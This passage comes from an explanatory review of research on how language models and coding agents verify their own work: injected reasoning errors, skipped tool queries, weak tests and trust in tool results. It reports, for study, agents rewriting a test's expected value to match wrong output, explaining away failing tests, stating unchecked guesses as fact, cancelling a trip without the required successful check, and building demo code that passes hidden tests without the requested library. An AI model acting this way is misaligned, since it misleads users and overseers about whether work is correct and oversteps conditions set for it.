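| Memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen's own thoughts, Qwen flagged only 23.3% of the errors. The label therefore had a large effect of its own, beyond any benefit from singling out the claim to examine.

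None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Even without a copy, the models usually reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues argue that the models can check the claim but have not learned to point out and reject a claim in their own thoughts. A low flagging rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can't correct its errors. The missing flag still matters to anyone who reads the reasoning, because the false step remains alongside a correct answer.

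In Tsui's experiment, moving the error did improve final answers. The results probably differ partly because Chen and colleagues told the model to audit its reasoning in every version, while Tsui's models simply continued from the error. That instruction may already have produced most of the possible improvement. The apparent source did matter in another of Chen and colleagues' tests, which used problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved. When a false claim appeared in its own thoughts, the model adopted it about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the claim came from an outside source.

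### Reasoning models

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's experiment. Their training includes many examples of corrections. Some of these models often responded to an error in their own turn by writing "Wait" without prompting, and QwQ-32B did so on 72.5% of the grade-school problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did slightly better after errors in its own turn (91.6%) than after errors in the user's message (88.9%).

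Training on corrections doesn't guarantee that a model will correct itself in every mode. Across the three sets, Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own turn 4.5% of the time with thinking off and 89.4% of the time with thinking on. Adding "Wait" with thinking off raised the recovery rate to 79.3%.

Other experiments found less benefit from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the false claim in all 57 of Chen and colleagues' trials, but Qwen3-30B, which also reasoned before answering, flagged it 53.3% of the time when it appeared in the model's own thoughts and 83.3% when a copy appeared as memory. Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning models were also lenient towards their own work, and that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

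Reasoning models can also recognise a bad line of thought when asked about it and still follow it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models almost always recognised when a passage of reasoning addressed a different question. When the researchers put such passages into the models' own thinking, accuracy fell sharply, by up to 92% of its original level.

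Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short passage of irrelevant reasoning. In 29, the model had stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check details within the irrelevant reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after passages that led to a wrong answer or solved a slightly different question, but even then accuracy recovered to at most about half its normal level.

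In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took the reasoning model Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to competition problems, cut them off at ten points, and had the model continue from each. Inserting "Wait" or "turtle" into the model's reasoning led to correct answers about as often as inserting nothing. The same words led to correct answers much more often when they came in a new user message.

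Jeon and colleagues then built a system that picks out solutions that are probably wrong, cuts each one off at a learned position, and adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." Average accuracy across four reasoning models and six maths benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. This shows that a new turn can help with errors a model made itself, which experiments with inserted errors can't show. However, part of the gain may come from the request to be concise, which could help a model finish within the limit on each solution's total length.

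## When a model uses a check that is available to it

Models that misread a medical scan often misread it again, but a tool can supply new evidence, such as a value from a database. It is hard to measure how often models fail to call a tool in everyday work, because an observer must first show that the model needed the evidence and could have obtained it.

### A missing field and a single query

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) built small puzzles that meet both conditions. Each puzzle has a table of five candidates, and the task is to determine whether exactly one qualifies. In one version, a candidate qualifies only if every required field is `YES`, but one field that could change the answer is `NOT_SUPPLIED`.

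In one puzzle, Lucas has YES in all three required fields. Emma has YES in two, and the third value is missing. If the missing value is NO, Lucas is the only candidate who qualifies, and the right answer is "established". If it is YES, two candidates qualify, and the right answer is "not established".

The prompt stated that a missing value is unknown, not false, and that there might be no single qualifying candidate. It also included instructions not to assume anything unstated. The model didn't have to work out what to check or how, because the prompt gave the exact location of the missing field and allowed one query, which would return the value.

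The open model Qwen3-32B answered 256 puzzles twice each, with different random seeds. It used the tool in 469 of the 512 responses. In 33 responses (6.4%), it declared a candidate established without making the query. In the puzzle with Lucas and Emma, the model noted in its reasoning that a YES for Emma would make two candidates qualify. It then left Emma out because it couldn't confirm the value, and answered Lucas. It had treated an unknown value as false, which the prompt ruled out.

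The 33 unsupported answers came from 31 puzzles, and for 29 of those puzzles, only one of the two attempts gave an unsupported answer. With the same prompt, the model could therefore fail or not depending on which tokens the software sampled, so the failures don't seem to come from a fixed inability to handle particular puzzles.

Gemma 4 31B made the query in all 512 of its responses. This doesn't show that Gemma is good at judging when it needs evidence, because Bronder didn't give it any complete tables. A model that calls every tool it is offered would get the same result. Gemma also had a different prompt format from Qwen and ran with Qwen's sampling settings instead of the ones Google recommends.

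### Right answers without support

Each puzzle has two hidden versions that look identical to the model. The answer "Lucas" is right in one and wrong in the other, so its correctness doesn't show whether the model had grounds for it. Bronder tested whether the information the model had seen was enough to support its answer. A program filled in the missing field with each permitted value and worked out the right answer each time. If those answers differed, the model needed the missing value, and any candidate it said was established without that value was unsupported.

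In a separate experiment with 64 incomplete tables, Qwen gave 54 correct answers (84%), but only 43 of its answers (67%) were supported. Of the other 21, 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. A benchmark that scored only accuracy would count the 11 lucky answers as successes. Similarly, a model may produce a legal chess position without ever running `status()`, so a legal position is not evidence that the model checked.

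About a third of the answers in this experiment were unsupported, compared with 6.4% in the larger one. The rate evidently depends heavily on the details of the setup, so neither figure measures how often models skip checks in ordinary use.

### What made the model change its answer

For each of the 33 unsupported answers, Bronder rebuilt the conversation exactly as it stood and continued it three times with the same random seed. Each continuation added a result for the query that the model hadn't made. The results differed only in one character, a code for the missing value.

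| Result of the query | What Qwen did |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out its answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| A value that supported its answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No value | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

The letters that stood for YES and NO changed from puzzle to puzzle, so the model couldn't have succeeded by withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter. With 33 cases, the true withdrawal rate could be as low as 91% after decisive evidence and as high as 9% after an empty reply.

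Qwen could use the evidence once it had it, so it failed by not requesting it. An extra turn without evidence made no difference, even though the model could have changed its answer to "not established". In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a new user message helped Qwen3-4B recover from failed solutions to maths problems. Another attempt at a maths problem can succeed because the problem contains everything needed to solve it, but rereading the table can't reveal a value that isn't there.

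Every correction changed a positive claim to "not established". Bronder didn't test whether evidence would also move the model from "not established" to a positive claim.

### An automatic checking rule

In the experiment with 64 incomplete tables, Bronder also had a program make the queries that Qwen had skipped. After Qwen gave its final answer, the program applied the test for support. If the answer was unsupported, the program made the query, gave Qwen the result and let it answer again.

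The program made 21 queries. Qwen corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been correct by luck, which now had support, so all 64 final answers were correct. The program didn't need to know which answers were wrong, which would have required having the hidden values in advance.

Another 32 puzzles had complete tables, and Qwen's answers to them stayed correct. In 30 of these, the program sent evidence Qwen didn't need, to test whether Qwen would abandon a correct answer. Because the program sent this evidence regardless of its rule, the experiment doesn't show how often the rule would cause needless queries.

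The rule depends on a label that marks the missing field and a short list of possible values. Few real tasks have either. A user's question may depend on a fact that is missing from the source with nothing to mark the gap, and the model has to notice it by comparing the question with the source.

### Invented facts that a model can use

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether models make that comparison. Its title uses "validity" to mean support in the source. The test involved no tools, since all the evidence was in the prompt. Madiraju took grade-school maths problems and added to each a question that began with an invented premise. Some premises were inert, meaning they gave the model nothing to calculate with, and others supplied a number it could use.

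In one example, the question was "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" The model replied that it couldn't determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. The original problem gave no price in either case.

The table shows results for four open models when the premise was about someone in the problem. Each percentage comes from 150 questions. A response that said the question couldn't be answered but then answered it counts in both categories.

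| Model | Flagged the gap: inert premise | Flagged the gap: usable premise | Gave an answer: inert premise | Gave an answer: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Madiraju also tried premises about someone who didn't appear in the problem. Across both sets, a usable premise reduced flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and increased answering by 9 to 37 points, and every difference was statistically significant. Three of the four models still flagged most of the usable premises in the table.

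Madiraju concludes that models tend to check whether they have enough material to produce an answer, and are less reliable at checking whether the source supports that material. But Madiraju also points out that accepting a premise introduced in the question may be ordinary conditional reasoning. If someone says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the natural reply is to work out what would follow, and no prompt in the main experiment told the models to reject such premises. Accepting an invented fact is riskier when it comes from a search result or another agent, but the experiment didn't test those cases.

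Two other findings are harder to explain as conditional reasoning. When the questions concerned a passage of text instead of a maths problem, models sometimes claimed that the passage itself stated the invented fact. Madiraju also altered or removed a number partway through a written solution and had Gemma-4-E2B continue from there. The model could have checked an altered number against the problem. When the number was missing late in the solution, the model had to work it out again, and it reached the right answer 97.9% of the time. When a wrong number took its place, the model could carry on without recalculating, and it reached the right answer only 34.5% of the time. It flagged the wrong numbers in about a third of cases.

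Madiraju tried to fix the problem by prompting Gemma-4-E2B to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. The model's accuracy on questions that had an answer fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This result comes from one prompt on one small model. Sadowski and Chudziak had more success with larger models when they asked about contradictions in a separate prompt, where the model didn't also have to solve the problem.

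### How often agents run their programs

Agents that write software can usually test it by running it, but some do so far more often than others. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a small task-management service from a written specification. Each model made 15 attempts and could read files, write files and run commands. Canedo recorded how often the models compiled the code and ran a demo script that tried out the finished program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the quality of every program from 1 to 10.

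| Model | Attempts in which it ran the demo | Average number of compilations | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 5.1 | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 8.6 | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 4.1 | 7.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 4.7 | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.7 | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 2.1 | 6.35 |

Canedo argues that the share of attempts in which a model runs the demo is a good proxy for its capability. The quality scores support this only loosely. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini wrote better programs than Haiku 4.5 but ran the demo less often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran it but scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

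Gemini 2.5 Flash compiled its code about twice per attempt, so it didn't skip every check. Compiling catches errors such as mismatched types, but a program that compiles may still fail when it runs. Luo and colleagues, who count compiling as a check, found that terminal agents almost always start a check. How often a model is found to check its work therefore depends partly on what counts as a check.

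### Whether writing more tests helps

An agent can also write new tests for its own code. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how often six models did this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Hidden tests determine whether an agent has resolved each issue. The harness was simple and let the agent run any command. Its prompt recommended testing the fix, but nothing enforced this.

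| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a new test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.4% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 89.2% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote new tests in only three of the 500 tasks and solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5. Models also wrote tests about as often in the tasks they solved as in those they didn't. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote tests in 84.4% of the tasks it solved and 78.9% of the others.

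GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in ways these figures don't include. Chen and colleagues counted only new files with names typical of tests, such as those beginning with `test_`. An agent that ran the project's existing tests, or tried out its fix with a short command, would not appear in the count.

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four of the models, telling two to write at least one new test and the other two not to write any. The table shows the number of tasks in which the model started or stopped writing tests as instructed.

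| Model | New instruction | Tasks with the intended change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test | 322 | 359 | 359 | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test | 185 | 371 | 366 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 342 | 317 | 304 | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 376 | 300 | 291 | −14.0% |

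None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, though, so the tests may have helped slightly. They also used a lot of resources, so skipping some of them seems less careless.

The tests may have mattered so little because most of them printed values instead of checking them. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 25 print statements and about five assertions, which are lines that raise an error if a condition is false. Printing a value helps only if the model notices that the value is wrong. And because the same model wrote the fix and the test, both can be based on the same misunderstanding.

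The choice of benchmark may matter too. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's warning that models may have seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and a model that remembers a fix has less to gain from testing it. The results are evidence about new test files on this benchmark and don't show that checking is useless in general.

### Skipped checks in everyday work

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives five examples of the model falling short of a competent human researcher. The examples come from problems that people flagged by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. Anthropic labels two of them "cheap verification skipped", which it defines as stating an easy-to-check guess as fact.

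In one of these, a user asked Claude to show which language was selected for dictation in the Claude app. Claude added the indicator to the main chat screen but left it out of the screen for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, reasoning that this screen had no language picker. Claude presented the omission as a design choice. When the user asked about it, Claude looked at the code and found that dictation on that screen did use a language setting. Claude had earlier examined the code where the indicator would go, but had not checked its claim about the language picker.

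The other example concerned code that determines which users can access which models. Claude kept proposing an existing function whose name sounded suitable. The user objected that the function needed information that nobody had assembled yet, and told Claude to read the source code. Claude read it and agreed, but later proposed the function again more than once. Claude's first mistake was skipping the check, while its later ones came from disregarding what the check had shown.

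In both cases, reading the relevant code exposed the error, so Claude could have avoided it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Claude could do the work but "simply decided not to". The examples don't show whether Claude considered checking, and because they are hand-picked failures, they can't be used to estimate how often it skips such checks.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports very high scores on tests of similar behaviour. In one, a teammate gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool and asks for something similar. The model should read the tool's documentation before it runs a command that could change the system. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum.

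In another test, the model has to find out why a computing job is failing. The evidence is confusing, and a model that investigates hastily could take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time. But the right response in this test is always to take no action, so a model can do well by being hesitant. Anthropic says this is why the older Opus 4.7 scored higher than the more capable Mythos 5.

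Good results on such tests don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. A third test measures whether models report obvious flaws in a dataset or in the code that analyses it. Opus 5 reported the flaws in every case. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did just as well, even though it had skipped easy checks in real sessions. The same card reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

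### Changing code that already works

A check is of little use if the model ignores the result. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after the correct fix had been applied to the code. The right response was to leave the code alone, although agents could still edit tests and documentation. They could tell the bug was gone by trying to reproduce it or by reading the project's history, where the latest entry was the fix.

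Gloaguen and colleagues tested five models, which made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. They then varied the prompt for two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
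| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the models to reproduce the bug didn't reduce needless changes unless the prompt also said that they could leave the code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. With only the bug report, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs. When told to reproduce it, Sonnet did so in 70.0% of runs and recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5%, up from 68.0%, but it left the code alone no more often. When the prompt allowed it to make no changes, Sonnet recognised the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone much more often.

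More reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a test for the bug to the project helped somewhat, but Sonnet still made needless changes in 27.3% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 30.0%.

Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias, but another of their experiments complicates that explanation. In 150 tasks, they applied a weaker model's faulty fix instead of the correct one, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Both models left faulty code unchanged more often than working code. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, because the second contains only bugs that the weaker model had failed to fix. Still, a general bias toward editing should have produced more changes here. The models probably often failed to tell a partial fix from a complete one.

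The prompt that worked best on fixed code hurt performance on this set. When it gave the models the option to make no changes, they left the faulty code unchanged in 81.3% and 93.6% of tasks.

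## Checks that are run and miss the error

An agent can test its work, see the test pass, and still deliver something wrong. The final result doesn't show how often tests miss errors, because the agent may have changed its work after testing it. Researchers need to know whether the work was correct when the agent tested it.

### Replaying the first complete solution

Luo and colleagues reconstructed that moment for ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times in the same simple harness, with a prompt that didn't tell the agent to test its work. Three language models read each recording without seeing the score and identified the command that completed the candidate. The researchers then reran the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the candidate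 was correct.

The replays worked 98% of the time, but the labels are less certain. On 20 recordings that people had also reviewed, the three models' labels were fully correct in 77% to 87% of cases.

The agents checked 99.53% of their candidates, though even listing a folder to confirm that a file exists counted as a check. The first round of checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong candidates and passed 90.25% of the correct ones. When those checks exposed an error in a wrong candidate, the agent then delivered a correct solution 49.36% of the time.

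| Model | Candidates correct | Wrong candidates detected | Detected errors repaired | Passed candidates that were correct | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
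| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their wrong candidates than Qwen3.5-9B did, probably because their errors were harder to catch and not because they tested less carefully. Stronger models make fewer of the errors that any run would expose, such as crashes.

An error that the first round of checks missed could still disappear later. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the candidate and the final solution. When each model's rates are multiplied out, repairs of errors that the first round exposed account for only about 19 of those points. The rest probably came from changes agents made after the first round had passed, or from recordings in which the labelling models placed the candidate too early.

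### What a pass is worth

These rates determine how much a passed check should reassure anyone. Suppose the agents produce 1,000 candidates at the average rates:

- 319 candidates are correct, and 90.25% of them pass, which makes 288.
- 681 candidates are wrong, and 38.57% of them escape detection, which makes 263.

Of the 551 candidates that pass, 288 are correct:

P(correct | pass) = 288 / (288 + 263) ≈ 52%

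This calculation uses averages across models and counts the few checks that gave no usable result as passes. Luo and colleagues instead calculated the figure for each model and then averaged the results, which gives 51.52%.

A correct candidate was about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass is weak evidence that a candidate is correct. The chance that a passed candidate is correct also depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. If 80% of candidates had been correct, about 90% of those that passed the same checks would have been correct. A failed check was much stronger evidence, because 92.65% of the candidates that failed one were wrong.

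### Errors that agents build on

An agent that accepts a false pass may build more work on the error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, tested ten agents on 73 software features, each divided into two to ten stages taken from the history of a real project. Each agent received the specification for one stage at a time and extended its own earlier code. Hidden tests ran after every stage, but the agent never saw the results.

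On average, the agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the complete feature worked at the end in 28.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% on first stages and 49.3% on complete features.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The rate was about 95% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three language models judged whether an agent had noticed, and a researcher who independently labelled 60 of these stages agreed with them on 56. Nobody had told the agents that anything was wrong, and the next specification required something new, so nothing in particular prompted them to look back. Agents noticed an error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

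The missed errors hurt later stages. The new behaviour in a stage worked 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed and 22.6% of the time if it had failed. Harder features don't explain most of this difference, because it remained large (72.6% against 29.0%) when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task.

The agents' own tests were a weak indicator of whether their work was correct. The last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. The new behaviour was correct in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages in which the last run failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the last test result barely predicted correctness, with 68.6% of its work correct after a pass and 68.1% after a failure. Passes were even less reliable in stages that followed an undetected or unrepaired failure, where only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a pass were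 correct.

A pass seems to be less informative here than in Luo and colleagues' experiment, partly because the researchers examined checks at different points in the agent's work. Luo and colleagues recorded the first checks of a candidate, before the agent had responded to them. By the end of a stage, an agent has usually fixed whatever its tests could find, and most of the remaining errors are ones its tests can't detect.

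Failing tests didn't help much either, because agents explained them away. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Some of these explanations were probably right, since nearly half of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. An agent can check by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases. After the first stage, even this check couldn't rule out that the agent had caused the failure, because the code it started from included its own earlier work.

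### Why a check misses an error

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined what was wrong with the checks. Their 17 tasks involved finite element analysis, which calculates how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. Six models worked as agents in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 were wrong. Three language models classified the faults in the agents' checking for each wrong program, and a fourth settled the 145 cases in which the first three didn't fully agree. A wrong program could have more than one checking fault.

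| Fault in the checking | Failed trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
| Tests covered only general properties that a wrong program can also have | 175 | 70.3% |
| Tests shared a mistake with the program | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after its last test | 15 | 6.0% |
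| Tests allowed too large a margin of error | 11 | 4.4% |

These shares describe only failed trials. Successful agents may also have tested too few cases and been lucky, so the table doesn't show how much each fault raises the risk of failure.

In some of the faults in the table, the test did not miss an error. When Kimi K3 calculated the stress in a stretched metal bar, its test contained the right expected value and caught the mistake. The model then replaced that value with a calculation that matched its wrong output. Harness design is partly responsible for the 15 cases in which the agent changed the program after its last test. Fourteen of them occurred in a harness that required the agent's latest piece of code to run without an error, but didn't require the submitted program to be the one the agent had tested.

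#### Too few cases

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to calculate how three-dimensional objects vibrate and tested it only on a cube lined up with the coordinate axes. Such a regular shape can't reveal mistakes in how a program handles irregular ones. The program passed the tests but then gave wrong results for a distorted shape.

Choosing more relevant tests helps only somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in each of 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B tried to fix software bugs. When the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, its fix was still wrong 28% of the time. When it had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, its fix was wrong 40% of the time.

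Wang and colleagues found a similar limit. The new behaviour was correct in 54.9% of stages when an agent's tests covered every requirement, and in 42.1% when they covered only some.

#### Margins that let a zero answer pass

Programs that calculate with decimals rarely produce exactly the expected number, so tests usually allow a small margin. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a margin larger than the movement it was trying to measure. Its test had the same flaw as this one, in which the numbers are only an illustration:

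```python
expected = 0.0003
assert abs(result - expected) < 0.001   # also passes if result is 0
```

A program that always returned zero would pass the test. Luna's program passed its own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. This fault in the test was rare, but it is easy to overlook because the test does compare the output with the right value.

#### Expected values that repeat the mistake

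A test compares a program's output with an expected value, so it can miss an error if the agent made the same mistake in working out that value. In another task about stretched metal, Kimi K3 misunderstood one of the material's properties and used that misunderstanding both to write the program and to work out the expected results. The two agreed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

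Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent had inherited no earlier error and its own tests covered every requirement and passed, yet the hidden tests failed. In a sample of 60, they looked up the first expectation that the agent's code had failed to meet. The specifications stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. The agents therefore had the information to write a correct test, but had misread or overlooked it.

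A model's tests can miss errors in its own programs even when it writes the tests separately. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification alone. Claude Fable 5's tests rejected only 13% of the wrong programs it had written for the same request, though this estimate comes from seven projects and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's tests rejected 84% of its wrong programs, but this may partly be because they rejected too much, since a correct program written by people passed them only 42% of the time.

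In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found tests that were too strict. They asked 19 models to write verifiers that would accept every valid solution to a task and reject every invalid one. The verifiers were consistently better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, often because they required a format or method that the task didn't. The models missed this when they tested their verifiers, because they either used solutions that met the same unnecessary requirements or never confirmed that any correct solution passed. When an agent's tests and its work share an assumption, the tests can therefore miss errors in that work and also reject valid work done differently.

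Models can write demanding tests when that is their only task. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), a Claude agent wrote up to 50 test inputs for each of 41 recent programming-contest problems. The programs under test came from other attempts by language models, and all had passed the contest's sample tests. The agent's inputs exposed 95.2% of the faulty programs, compared with 80.9% for the best alternative method. Because the contest hadn't released its full tests, these figures are better for comparing methods than as absolute detection rates.

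Skill at writing programs is also a poor predictor of skill at testing them. Hamdi and colleagues had models do each task separately, without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both tasks.

The researchers then had one of these two models write the program and the other test it without seeing the source code. In one trial, Fable's program matched a known solution to within about 0.00000000001. But Astra tested it with other loads and shapes and found two separate mistakes, which Fable corrected.

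When Astra wrote programs and Fable tested them, 79 of 85 programs (93%) were correct, compared with 82% when Astra worked alone. When Fable wrote and Astra tested, 88% were correct, barely more than the 87% Fable achieved alone. Neither model could run code when working alone, so the gains could come from adding a second model, from running the programs, or from both.

#### Tests of the wrong property

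A test can be accurate and still be weak evidence that the output is right. In a task about vibrating objects, GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix in its program was symmetric and that the program responded properly when the whole object moved without changing shape. A correct program has these properties, but so do many wrong ones. GLM-5.2 treated them as proof that its method was correct, but the program failed on a distorted shape.

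An agent can make the same mistake with a test that someone else wrote. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when a task can't or shouldn't be completed. In one task, an agent had to match peaks in a person's heart rate with location and symptom records and report only verified findings. Two of the location records placed the person about 7 km apart within ten minutes, too far to go on foot. The agent's verification tool, `verify_wellness_evidence`, compared only the times of the records.

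None of the ten models the researchers list for this case treated the distance as a problem. Some ran the tool, got a positive result and reported their findings with full confidence. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment", which may have been true but was irrelevant to the distance. Others suggested that the person was "likely in transit". That explanation is more reasonable than the researchers imply, since 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car. But the models had no evidence that the person was in a car, and checking the times couldn't provide any.

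### Trusting what a tool returns

Relying on a tool's result is often sensible, although the tool can be wrong. For example, a model that runs `status()` on a chess position should accept the result if the function reports an impossible check.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers corrupted the results of web searches, code execution and work delegated to other agents. The agents often adopted the false results, even for questions they had answered correctly without the tool. Sometimes an agent questioned a result in its reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning. Prompting agents to verify results reduced the problem.

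More capable models don't necessarily rely less on their tools. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a graph neural network, a model trained to classify items by their links to other items. The agents adopted almost all of its answers, and those built on stronger language models adopted even more, although they more often had better alternatives of their own. The network could make mistakes, so the result doesn't show that agents are wrong to rely on a compiler or a proof checker.

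Agents also sometimes disregard a tool's result. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agent was told to cancel a trip only if a check of the traveller's details succeeded, but the tool for that check always returned an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It looked up the traveller's account instead and cancelled.

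In tasks where the reason to hold back appeared only in a tool's output, agents failed to hold back in 37.4% of runs. In 74% of these failures, the agent had already received that output. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly failed to comply with what they knew. However, some agents may have overlooked the reason, which would be a failure to detect it.

### Passing every test without building the library

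Sometimes an agent passes accurate tests without producing what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a web page table component from React in another web framework, Angular. Users can sort and select the table's rows and resize its columns. The instructions required a library of parts that other developers could reuse, and ruled out "monolithic demos".

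The researchers scored the results with 222 hidden tests that operated the table in a browser. Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5, each made nine attempts. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the hidden tests any number of times, but it saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

Eleven of those 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never used the tests and scored 161, within the range of 148 to 189 for the six runs without access to them.

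A browser test needs a page that displays the table, so the agents that used the tests also built a demo page. Ma and colleagues examined whether the page's sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation came from the library. In 7 of the 12 runs, the demo page had its own code for at least one of these features, and the library's version was missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

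To confirm this, the researchers replaced parts of the library with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. In a Claude run whose demo page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Both runs had a perfect overall score.

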